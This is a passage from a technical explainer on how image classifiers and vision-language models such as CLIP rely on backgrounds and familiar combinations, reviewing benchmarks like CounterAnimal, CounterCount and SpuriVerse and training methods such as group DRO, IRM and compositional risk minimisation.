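| EVA-02 Large, whole image | 94.1% | 85.9% | 8.2 points |

The larger model's gap is about half the smaller one's. Cropping removes only about a quarter of ConvNeXt's gap, so the animals may be harder to recognise in the rare settings, for example because they are partly hidden. The choice of backgrounds may also contribute to the gap. Janouskova and colleagues describe the common backgrounds as those where CLIP does well and the rare ones as those where its accuracy drops. If the dataset's makers selected backgrounds this way, they will have picked some photographs that are hard for reasons other than rarity.

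### Rare combinations or absent ones?

None of these gaps measures how well a classifier handles a combination that was completely absent from training while both of its parts were present. In most of the tests, either the combinations also occur in training or nobody knows whether they do:

| Test | What is unusual | Did training include the combination? |
|---|---|---|
| New cameras | The background | No, but the background itself is also new |
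| Satellite images by region | The share of each region | The regions were present, but the years are new |
| ObjectNet | Background, viewpoint and rotation | Unknown, because ImageNet doesn't label them |
| Swapped backgrounds | The background | Unknown for the same reason |
| *NICO++* with new contexts | The context | No, but the context itself is also new |
| CounterAnimal | The background | Unknown, but probably rare rather than absent in many cases |

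Like the standard version of Waterbirds, the tests on photographs are weak evidence about compositional shift, because a classifier that does well on rare combinations or new surroundings may still fail on combinations that were absent from its training data.

Labelled contexts would allow a stricter test. The version of NICO++ used by Yang and colleagues has 60 classes and six contexts, which make 360 groups. A researcher could remove one context from each class, keep every context paired with many other classes, and train a network on the remaining 300 groups. If the 62,657 training photographs were evenly spread across the groups, this would set aside about 10,400 for testing. A second network, trained on the same number of photographs but with all 360 groups, would show how much of any drop in accuracy came from the missing combinations rather than from hard photographs. The labels would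 have to be thorough, because a photograph filed under "grass" may also show water, so a supposedly missing combination could still be in the training set.

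## Does training on web-scale data remove the problem?

A dataset of 400 million pictures from the web probably contains some cows on beaches, so fewer combinations will be new to a model trained on it. Such models do much better on unusual photographs than models trained only on ImageNet. But no dataset can cover every combination, and models still make more errors on those that were rare or absent in training.

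### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns images into embeddings and another that does the same for text. It trains on captioned images from the web, and learns to place each image's embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

A developer can then use CLIP as a classifier without further training:

1. Write a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a seal".
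2. Compute the embedding z of the image and the embedding t of each caption.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the image and each caption, s = z·t / (‖z‖‖t‖).
4. Choose the label whose caption has the highest similarity.

To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a constant, usually about 100, and applies the softmax function. If the similarity is 0.27 for "cow" and 0.25 for "seal", the odds are e² to 1, which gives "cow" a probability of 88%. A small change in similarity can therefore change the answer. The image's embedding describes the whole picture, including the background. If most web photographs of seals show beaches, the sand and surf in a picture of a cow may bring its embedding closer to that of "a photo of a seal".

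### The gains from web-scale training

The benefit of web-scale data is clearest in comparisons between models that do equally well on ordinary photographs. In 2025 tests by Janouskova and colleagues, SigLIP2 and ConvNeXt V2-Tiny both scored about 82% on ImageNet, but SigLIP2 scored 35 points higher on the whole images of ObjectNet. SigLIP2 learned from images and captions, as CLIP did. ConvNeXt V2-Tiny is a small network, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

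Models like CLIP also do well on drawings, which combine familiar objects with a different style. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report that ViT-B/32, a small version of OpenAI's 2021 CLIP, scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same classes. They estimate that a model trained only on ImageNet would score about 14% on the sketches even if it reached 68% on ImageNet.

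### Do the training images resemble the test images?

CLIP may do well on sketches because it has seen very similar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classified 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with no similar training image.

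This correlation doesn't prove that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, because the kinds of sketch that are common on the web may also be easier. The researchers therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They started with a version of LAION that had about 200 million images, without most of the duplicates, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. The remaining data was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. These are the scores of CLIP ViT-B/32 after training on each version:

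| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| Without close matches to the sketches | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 44.1% |
| Without close matches to ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 68.8% | 50.1% | 43.7% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

Removing the close matches lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points to 44.8%, still about 31 points above the 14% expected from ImageNet alone. Accuracy on ObjectNet hardly changed. Very similar training images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on these tests.

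However, the experiment kept some training images that could help. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed close matches such as other sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats. CLIP could have learned about sketches from the sketches of cats and about dogs from photographs, which would be compositional generalisation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether CLIP did this.

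*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed drawings and other renditions from CLIP's training data. It compared models trained on about 57 million natural images from LAION with models trained on the same number of images from the unfiltered collection, of which roughly 8% to 14% were renditions. The models trained without renditions did significantly worse on them at every dataset size. CLIP's success on sketches thus depends partly on its training data including sketches of at least some objects, though this experiment tests a new style, not a new combination of a known style and a known object.

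Kempf et al. (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested new combinations of class and style by training CLIP on some classes in a given style and testing it on other classes in that style. The models generalised only weakly, and did worse than a model that had seen the test classes in the test style. Variety in the training styles was essential, but adding examples of other classes in the test style could make results worse than leaving that style out altogether.

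According to Kempf et al., this problem shrank when the added examples came only from classes that were not among the possible answers in the test. This is probably because a model that has seen drawings of cats but not of dogs learns to associate drawings with cats. It can mislabel a drawing of a dog as a cat only if "cat" is one of the possible answers. The same kind of association may explain why the networks that saw each colour with only some digits did worse than chance on the missing combinations.

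### Does it matter how often two objects appear together?

Since no dataset can cover every pair of objects, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) studies how CLIP's accuracy depends on how often two objects share a training caption, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the share of training captions that mention both a and b. Suppose "broom" and "bucket" each appear in one caption in 1,000. If they were unrelated, one caption in a million would contain both. If ten in a million do, the PMI is ln 10, or 2.3. The researchers generated images of pairs with high and low PMI and found that accuracy rose with PMI. CLIP identified the same object, such as a broom, less often when the other object was one that rarely shares a caption with it.

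*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) is more encouraging. It reports that CLIP's performance on pairs of objects that never occurred together in training can be predicted from how often each object occurred individually. If so, CLIP can recognise a new pair of common objects. Both findings can hold if performance depends mostly on how common each object is and less on whether the pair is familiar. A model could then handle many new pairs but still do worse on them than on familiar ones.

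### Familiar captions

When a picture contains several objects, the model must also work out which attribute belongs to which object, and CLIP often fails to do this. It may match a picture of a red cube and a blue cylinder to the caption "a blue cube and a red cylinder" about as well as to the correct one, because both captions contain the same words. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2026) reports that the weakness appears when CLIP compares images with text, not within the image or text embeddings.

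Developers have tried to correct this by training CLIP further, and their methods have raised scores on tests of compositional reasoning. Peng, Uselis and colleagues examined whether these models had learned to match attributes with objects in general or memorised particular pairings (*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, on the ICML 2026 website).

Researchers built artificial tests in which all, some or none of the feature pairings had occurred in training. Nine versions of CLIP were most accurate when all the pairings had occurred, less accurate when only some had, and least accurate when none had.

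They then looked at three existing benchmarks, including ARO VG-A, where a model must choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. They checked which pairings also occur in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs that they used as a stand-in for the further training data. The overlap with COCO was 79.8% for the correct captions and 41.8% for the wrong ones. A model could therefore improve its score by preferring familiar captions, whatever the image showed. If the percentages are shares of captions, a rule that picks the familiar caption when only one is familiar, and guesses otherwise, would score 50% + (79.8% − 41.8%)/2 = 69%.

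To remove this hint, Peng and colleagues kept only the examples in which all the pairings occur in COCO or none do. This changed the ranking of the methods. Accuracy also generally fell from seen to unseen pairings on the other two benchmarks, BiVLC and VisMin, but the results were noisier. On ARO VG-A, only 1.2% of the examples contain no pairing from COCO, so it has little data on entirely new pairings. COCO also only approximates what the models saw, since CLIP's original training data may contain pairings that COCO lacks.

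The best models compared in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) had all been trained further on COCO. They averaged 56% to 58% across a set of compositional benchmarks, compared with 52% for the original CLIP. Several of those benchmarks take their images from COCO or from Visual Genome, another collection of photographs. The paper notes that some of the improvement may therefore be specific to these sources.

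### New pairs of colour and shape

Some models do very well on new combinations when there is only one object. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) rendered cubes, cylinders, spheres and cones in eight colours, for 32 colour-shape pairs. They trained three models on some pairs and tested them on others, such as a red cube after training on red spheres and grey cubes. The models had to choose among all 32 labels, so they could wrongly choose a familiar pair.

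CLIP compares separate embeddings of the image and the text, while ViLT processes the image and the words together. Diffusion Classifier uses the image generator Stable Diffusion. It adds noise to the image and chooses the caption that best helps the generator predict that noise.

| Model (2025 tests) | Familiar pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, before further training | 80.6% | 87.4% |
| CLIP, after further training | 95.6% | 91.2% |
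| ViLT, before further training | 50.0% | 44.9% |
| ViLT, after further training | 94.7% | 77.2% |
| Diffusion Classifier, before further training | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Diffusion Classifier, after further training | 97.2% | 99.5% |

After further training, Diffusion Classifier had no trouble with the new pairs. CLIP lost four points, less than the variation between its runs. ViLT lost more than 17 points and made errors such as labeling a cyan cone blue.

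But the pairs were missing only from the further training data. CLIP scored 87.4% on them before that training, probably because its original web data included many red cubes. The results show that training on some pairs need not damage the recognition of others, but not how well CLIP would do on a pair it had never been trained on.

The models ranked differently on pictures with two objects. When all three candidate labels were new pairs, ViLT scored 99.3%, CLIP 80.2% and Diffusion Classifier 72.8%. All three models had great difficulty with "left" and "right" when the options also included familiar labels. The best model for one kind of new combination may therefore be a poor choice for another.

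### Does CLIP still rely on backgrounds?

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. CLIP ViT-B/16 was 23.8 points less accurate on the resulting 33,000 pictures than on the originals. Its accuracy hardly changed for a few classes and fell by more than 50 points for others.

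Some of this drop may come from the editing, because the comparison has no control like the same-class backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues used.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of animals on common and rare backgrounds. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common set and 46.6% of the rare set. To find out why, the researchers blocked out parts of each image inside the network and measured how much the similarity to CLIP's chosen label fell. They counted an error as caused by the background if the most important parts lay mainly there.

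Only 6.2% of the errors in the common set and 7.3% in the rare set were background-driven. These errors affected 2.0% and 3.4% of all images in the two sets, so they explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This supports the suspicion that CounterAnimal's rare set is harder for reasons other than its backgrounds. But the method may underestimate the background's effect. If CLIP scores "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally, the grass behind the animal may determine the prediction, even though most of the evidence for "cheetah" comes from the spots.

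### How a vision-language model answers a question

Vision-language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini can answer in words instead of choosing from a list of captions. In a common design, an image encoder, often similar to CLIP's, turns the picture into a series of vectors. A small network converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model takes them and the question as input and produces the answer one word or part of a word at a time.

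A model that combines an image encoder with a language model can rely on shortcuts in either part. The image encoder may poorly represent an object that appears in an unusual setting, as CLIP's can. The language model has learned from a great deal of text, so it may give the usual answer even if the picture shows something else.

### Animals with too many legs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested the second possibility with altered pictures of familiar things, including birds with three legs, mammals with five, and an Adidas logo with four stripes. They showed the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, all released in 2025.

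All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy on the altered ones, which also included flags, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids, was 17.05%. The best model, o4-mini, scored 20.25%. The five models averaged 1.0% on the altered birds and 2.5% on the altered mammals. Across all the altered pictures, 75.7% of the answers were the usual ones the researchers had predicted, such as "four" for the number of legs on a five-legged dog.

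A perfect score on the unaltered pictures doesn't show that the models counted anything, because they could have answered from memory. Similarly, a classifier can do well on held-out photographs of cows by relying on grass.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They generated 554 pairs of images, each with a normal version and one in which the number of some part had changed, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. They kept the background, lighting and viewpoint the same and checked every picture by hand. These are the scores when people and models chose from four answers:

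| Tested in 2026 | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The two most accurate models on altered images were Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), both free to download. GPT-5.6 Luna, the other commercial model in the study, scored below both. Larger models did better in most families, but all models were far less accurate on altered images than on normal ones.

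The human scores are somewhat inflated because they use the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, which removes many individual mistakes, while each model answered alone. But people saw each picture for only a few seconds, so the alterations can't have been hard to see.

Most of the models' wrong answers were also the usual number, which they gave for 39.1% of the altered images. They gave some other wrong number for 11.4%. If they had simply been bad at counting, their errors would have been more evenly spread. Counting ability did play a part, since accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. The models also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones.

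### Counting legs and naming animals

When a model answers that a five-legged dog has four legs, it has usually recognised the dog but inferred the number of legs from the kind of animal. A classifier that fails to recognise a cow on a beach is relying on the background to identify the animal. In both cases a strong correlation in the training data outweighs what the picture shows, but a model could fail every counting test and still name cows on beaches correctly.

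The tests also differ in how unusual the pictures are. Cows on beaches are rare, but rabbits with four ears almost never exist. The assumption that a rabbit has two ears is almost always right in ordinary use, so relying on it may be correct when a picture is unclear, but is harder to justify when all four ears are clearly visible.

Other tests are closer to naming an object. In the 2025 ORIC experiment, GPT-5 was much worse at judging whether an object was present when the object was unexpected. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on pictures that contradict common sense. The models had systematic trouble naming objects that rarely occur in such scenes. Most also scored only around 30% on naming colours, which is usually a simple task.

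### Do the models fail to see the evidence or fail to use it?

An image encoder might discard the extra leg, or the language model might ignore it. Alzahrani and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the question, the picture and the model's internal calculations.

Vo and colleagues first replaced the subject's name in the question, for example writing "animal" instead of "parrot". This made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture. When they added the subject's name to the image itself, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo, accuracy fell by another two to six points, so knowledge associated with the name also plays a part.

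Accuracy rose by 21 points when Vo and colleagues masked the background, but by only 4.3 points when Alzahrani and colleagues blurred the background and all of the animal except the parts to be counted. The studies used different models and pictures, so it is unclear why the first gain was so much larger.

The researchers then measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the picture contributes to the next step of the calculation. Qwen3-VL-8B gave 35.2% more attention to the relevant parts when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B the difference was 19.6%. This is only a correlation, because an altered part that is easy to see may both attract more attention and make the question easier to answer.

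To test whether attention affects the answer, they directly increased attention to the image regions that contained the relevant parts. In selected parts of the network, they added log α to each of these regions' attention scores, where α was 2 or 3. This doubles or triples a region's weight before the network rescales the weights to add up to one. In some runs they also blocked attention to the rest of the image. Accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models.

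The intervention adds no new information about the picture, so at least some of the evidence must have been available inside the models but had too little influence on the answer. But 3.3 points is only about a twelfth of the accuracy the models lose, on average, when images are altered. The figure is also optimistic because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best. They describe the evidence as partially available, and their results don't rule out that the image encoder loses much of it.

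Telling the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Letting four models reason at length before answering added 3.8 points.

### Shortcuts in ordinary photographs

The altered animals are artificial, so they don't show how often shortcuts cause errors on real photographs. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from 55,911 questions in existing benchmarks and collected the 11,225 that GPT-4o got wrong. They used GPT-4o to flag errors that might come from a misleading cue, and people checked the results. In one example, a model may take a person's umbrella as a sign of rain even though the sun is shining.

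For each of the 194 errors that passed this check, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading cue and ten without it. They kept an error only if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 questions, which they call SpuriVerse. They then tested 15 models, including these:

| Model (2025 tests) | Original SpuriVerse questions | Generated images with the cue | Random other questions |
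|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o scored low on the original questions partly because the set consists of questions it got wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini were not used to select the questions, but they also scored below chance. If the questions were merely hard, scores should fall towards chance, so the lower scores suggest that the same cues misled several models.

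The difference between the first and last columns still overstates the effect of the cues, because the random questions include many easy ones. A fairer comparison would use other questions that GPT-4o got wrong.

The 124 confirmed cases in SpuriVerse make up only about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share is probably higher because the selection was strict, but SpuriVerse does not show that such errors are common. The most prominent object in the picture misled the model in 37% of the cases, and objects that usually appear together misled it in 33%, so backgrounds were not the main problem.

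Warnings helped more here than in the counting test. When Yang, Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for misleading cues and not rely on them, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is about what random guessing would achieve. Its accuracy on the random questions fell by two percentage points.

A familiar background can also lead a model to report an object that isn't there, such as sheep on an empty green hillside. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies links between objects and backgrounds as an important cause of such errors, in experiments with models including Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

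### What is known about the strongest models?

Most of these results come from models that are no longer the best available. The newest commercial models tested on unusual pictures are Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both in CounterCount. None of the tests described here includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so it is unknown how much better those models would do.

In *MMOOC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two other recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on what they call "out-of-context" questions. The picture doesn't contain enough information to answer these questions, so the right response is to decline. The term doesn't refer here to objects in unusual places.

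The same benchmark has questions that a model can answer despite a mismatch between the question and the rest of the scene. When the models answered these in their own words, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.0%, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 87.8%. The scores combine accuracy with a rating of the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues warn that models may refuse questions they could answer, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model failed to recognise what was in the picture.

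## Which training methods help?

Even very large datasets lack some combinations, so researchers have looked for ways to train a more reliable classifier on the data they have. The methods a developer can use depend on whether they know the group each training image belongs to, the source it came from, or how to change the images or the network. Several methods work well when a combination is rare in the training data, but most of them help much less when it is missing.

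### When the developer knows the groups

If every training image in Waterbirds is labelled with its background as well as its bird, the simplest remedy is to balance the four combinations of bird and background. A developer could keep 56 images from each group, the size of the smallest, but this would discard 95% of the data. Sampling equally often from each group keeps all the data, but each image of a waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land, and a large network may memorise the 56 images of waterbirds on land.

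Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, adjusts the balance during training. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of R_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and R_g is the average loss on group g. The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, starts with equal weights, and repeats three steps:

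1. Pick a group g at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Update θ as in ordinary training, but multiply the size of the step by q_g.

If η is 0.1 and the loss on waterbirds on land stays 1 higher than the loss on landbirds on land, the ratio of their weights grows by 10.5% each time both groups have had an update. After 20 such rounds it is 7.4 to 1.

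Group DRO fails if the network memorises the training set, because the loss is then close to zero on every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one text task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. The penalty doesn't work on its own, and it greatly lowered worst-group accuracy in ordinary training (ERM).

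*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes retraining only the last layer. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes the encoder, and fits a new final layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. The idea is that ordinary training learns the core features well enough, but the final layer gives the background too much weight. If waterbirds on land have the embedding (1, −1), as in the earlier example, a few of them in the balanced set are enough to tilt the boundary and correct the error.

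Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They conclude that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but that the classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. A new final layer can only reweight the features it receives, so it can't supply a core feature that the encoder never learned.

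The main drawback of these methods is that they need group labels, although last-layer retraining needs them only for the small balanced set. They also need images of every group, since even group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss, considers only the groups in the training data.

### When the data comes from several sources

A developer may not know the groups but may know which camera, hospital or country each image came from. Researchers call such sources domains or environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses them to look for features whose relation to the label is the same across all of them.

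*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines an invariant predictor as a representation Φ with a classifier w on top of it, where w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment at once. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the objective as

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), provided that w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. This is hard to solve directly because checking the condition means finding the best classifier in each environment. Developers therefore use a penalty instead, which *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) writes as

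minimise Σ [R_e(h) + α × (slope of R_e(t·h) at t = 1)²].

Here h is the whole network, t multiplies its outputs, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the outputs are the best possible for an environment, scaling them slightly up or down can't reduce the loss, so the slope is zero.

In the red and green digits from *Gradient Starvation*, for example, colour predicts the correct label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, while shape does so 75% of the time in both. A classifier that uses only colour, with 85% confidence, is underconfident in the first part (slope −0.087) and overconfident in the second (slope +0.087). A classifier that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, has a slope of zero in both.

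Without the penalty, the colour classifier has a lower total loss (0.85) than the shape classifier (1.12). The penalty adds 0.015 × α to the colour classifier's total, so the shape classifier has the lower loss once α exceeds about 19. Switching from colour to shape reduces accuracy on the training distribution from 85% to 75%. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both parts, the colour classifier's slopes would also have been zero, and no value of α would have helped.

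IRM therefore depends on how the environments differ. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in one linear model, the data are generally enough to identify the core features if the spurious features vary in every direction across environments. This requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, so at least eleven for ten dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer environments may be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

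A small penalty also doesn't guarantee that the network has learned an invariant rule. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) construct a predictor with a very small penalty that matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data. On other inputs, it matches the predictor that ordinary training would produce. In a new environment far enough from the training environments, it therefore relies on spurious features for most inputs.

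Zhou and colleagues compared methods on data in which all environments shared a strong spurious correlation and on data in which they didn't. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds, shared correlation | Waterbirds, none shared | CelebA, shared correlation | CelebA, none shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68% | 84% | 76% | 89% |
| IRM | 74% | 86% | 82% | 90% |
| Group DRO | 79% | 87% | 85% | 91% |

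Better data raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 16 points on Waterbirds and 13 on CelebA, more than either method did on the original data. With the better data, the two methods added little further accuracy. The gain reflects more than diversity, because removing the shared correlation also makes the shortcut less useful. Zhou and colleagues recommend collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more from similar ones.

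### Why did ordinary training do so well in DomainBed?

Papers on training with several domains used to be hard to compare because they used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing the final model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced a common testbed called DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three selection rules. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented ordinary training carefully, it matched the state of the art on all the datasets. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model.

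One possible reason is that the special methods do worse on the training data. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that adding a penalty can raise the training loss enough to hurt accuracy on both familiar and new distributions. It proposes reducing the penalty only until doing so would raise the training loss. This makes sense if the object predicts the label as well as the background does. On the coloured digits, it would seem to rule out the shape classifier, because its training loss is higher.

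Another possible reason, given by Salaudeen and colleagues, is that many benchmarks contain no shift that makes a shortcut harmful. The tests also differ from tests of compositional shift. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment* that studies of domain generalisation usually train on every class in every available domain and then test on a new domain. DomainBed is good evidence against assuming that a specialised method beats ordinary training, but it doesn't measure how well either handles a missing combination.

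### Changing the images or the network

A developer who can collect or edit images can break the correlation directly. In Madan and colleagues' experiments on objects and viewpoints, adding more combinations to the training set was the most reliable improvement. Editing existing images can sometimes replace collecting new ones. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, then changed the relationship between colour and label for the test. With 500 training images, a network given the digits in grey scored 82%, compared with 72% for IRM and 69% for ordinary training on the coloured versions. With 2,000 images, the scores were 93%, 91% and 90%.

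Turning the images grey works because the developer knows that colour is irrelevant. The same edit would be harmful if the task were to recognise ripe fruit. Removing the background can also be harmful if the background is relevant to the task.

The developer can also change the network's design. Camposampiero and colleagues propose Attribute Invariant Networks, which need fewer resources than a separate network for each attribute. Each attribute has its own small encoder and final layer, and all attributes share one large network. The model processes the picture once for each attribute. During training, an error in naming the colour updates the colour encoder and the shared network but not the shape encoder.

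In the experiments, only the first layer of a ResNet-18 was separate for each attribute, which added 6.4% to 16% more parameters, compared with 300% to 600% for separate networks. These are the scores on new combinations in the hardest setting, where a test image may share only one attribute value with any training image:

| Network | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 41.6% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
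| Attribute Invariant Network | 54.0% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| Separate networks | 70.8% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 54.0% |

The improvement is large for such a small change, but even the best scores are far below the 93% to 100% that ResNet-18 reached on familiar combinations. Camposampiero and colleagues note that the design doesn't guarantee that the network keeps the attributes separate, because the attributes still share most of the network. The design also requires a label for every attribute the network separates, and nobody has shown that it works on ordinary photographs.

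Wang and colleagues apply a related idea to pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2. They first freeze the encoder and train two final layers, one for the class and one for the domain, which must use perpendicular directions in the embedding. They then freeze these layers and train the encoder to fit them. This aims for the arrangement that Uselis and colleagues later found necessary for stable generalisation.

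In tests built from four image collections, including wildlife camera and satellite images, Wang and colleagues report that their method did better on unseen pairs of class and domain than other ways of fine-tuning. They prove under simplifying assumptions that the training images will have the desired arrangement, but they point out that images of a missing combination may not have it. The method needs a domain label for every image.

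### Compositional risk minimisation

Mahajan and colleagues designed compositional risk minimisation (CRM) specifically for missing groups. It uses their theory that a picture's fit to a group depends on a sum of energies, one for each attribute. For Waterbirds without waterbirds on land, it works as follows:

1. Learn one energy per attribute value. A pretrained network with a new final layer produces four numbers for each picture x, which are its energies for "waterbird", "landbird", "water" and "land". A low energy means a good fit.
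2. Add the energies. The score of a group z is −E(x, z) + log p(z) − B(z), where E(x, z) is the sum of the two energies, p(z) is the group's share of the training set and B(z) is a bias that the network learns. Training adjusts the energies and biases so that the right group gets the highest probability among the three in the data.
3. Replace the training frequencies with test frequencies. The developer substitutes log q(z) for log p(z), where q(z) is the group's expected share in use. If this is unknown, all four groups get 25%. Waterbirds on land had a share of zero in training, which would have ruled them out.
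4. Compute the missing bias. Training never adjusted B for waterbirds on land, so CRM calculates new biases for all the groups:

B*(z) = log of the average over training images x of [exp(−E(x, z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(−E(x, z′) − B(z′))],

where the sum covers the groups z′ in the training data.

The bias stands in for the constant that makes the probabilities of all pictures in a group add up to one. Calculating this constant directly would require summing over every possible picture. CRM instead uses the training images as a sample, and the denominator corrects for some kinds of picture being more common in that sample than others. Importance weighting in cross-validation uses the same correction.

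To classify a picture, CRM converts the four scores into probabilities and adds those of the two waterbird groups. In the earlier example, the picture had an 86% probability of showing a waterbird on land. If the bias for that group were 3 too high, the probability would fall to 24%.

When Mahajan and colleagues removed one group, skipping the last step and using the learned biases instead of the calculated ones reduced worst-group accuracy from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA.

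### Rare groups and absent groups are different problems

To compare methods on missing groups, Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training and validation data, left the test set unchanged, and averaged the results over all choices of the removed group. Besides the two image datasets, the table includes MultiNLI, where a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and where negation words such as "never" act as a shortcut. All the scores are worst-group accuracies:

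| Dataset and method | All groups present | One group removed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 62.3% | 43.0% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 87.3% | 42.3% |
| Waterbirds, CRM | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| CelebA, ERM | 52.0% | 39.0% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 91.0% | 67.8% |
| CelebA, CRM | 89.0% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI, ERM | 68.0% | 7.5% |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 57.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, CRM | 74.7% | 58.7% |

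On Waterbirds, group DRO is 25 points better than ordinary training when all groups are present, but no better when one is missing. It scores slightly higher than CRM on the standard dataset, so a developer who chose a method by those results would pick group DRO, and would lose 36 points if a group turned out to be missing.
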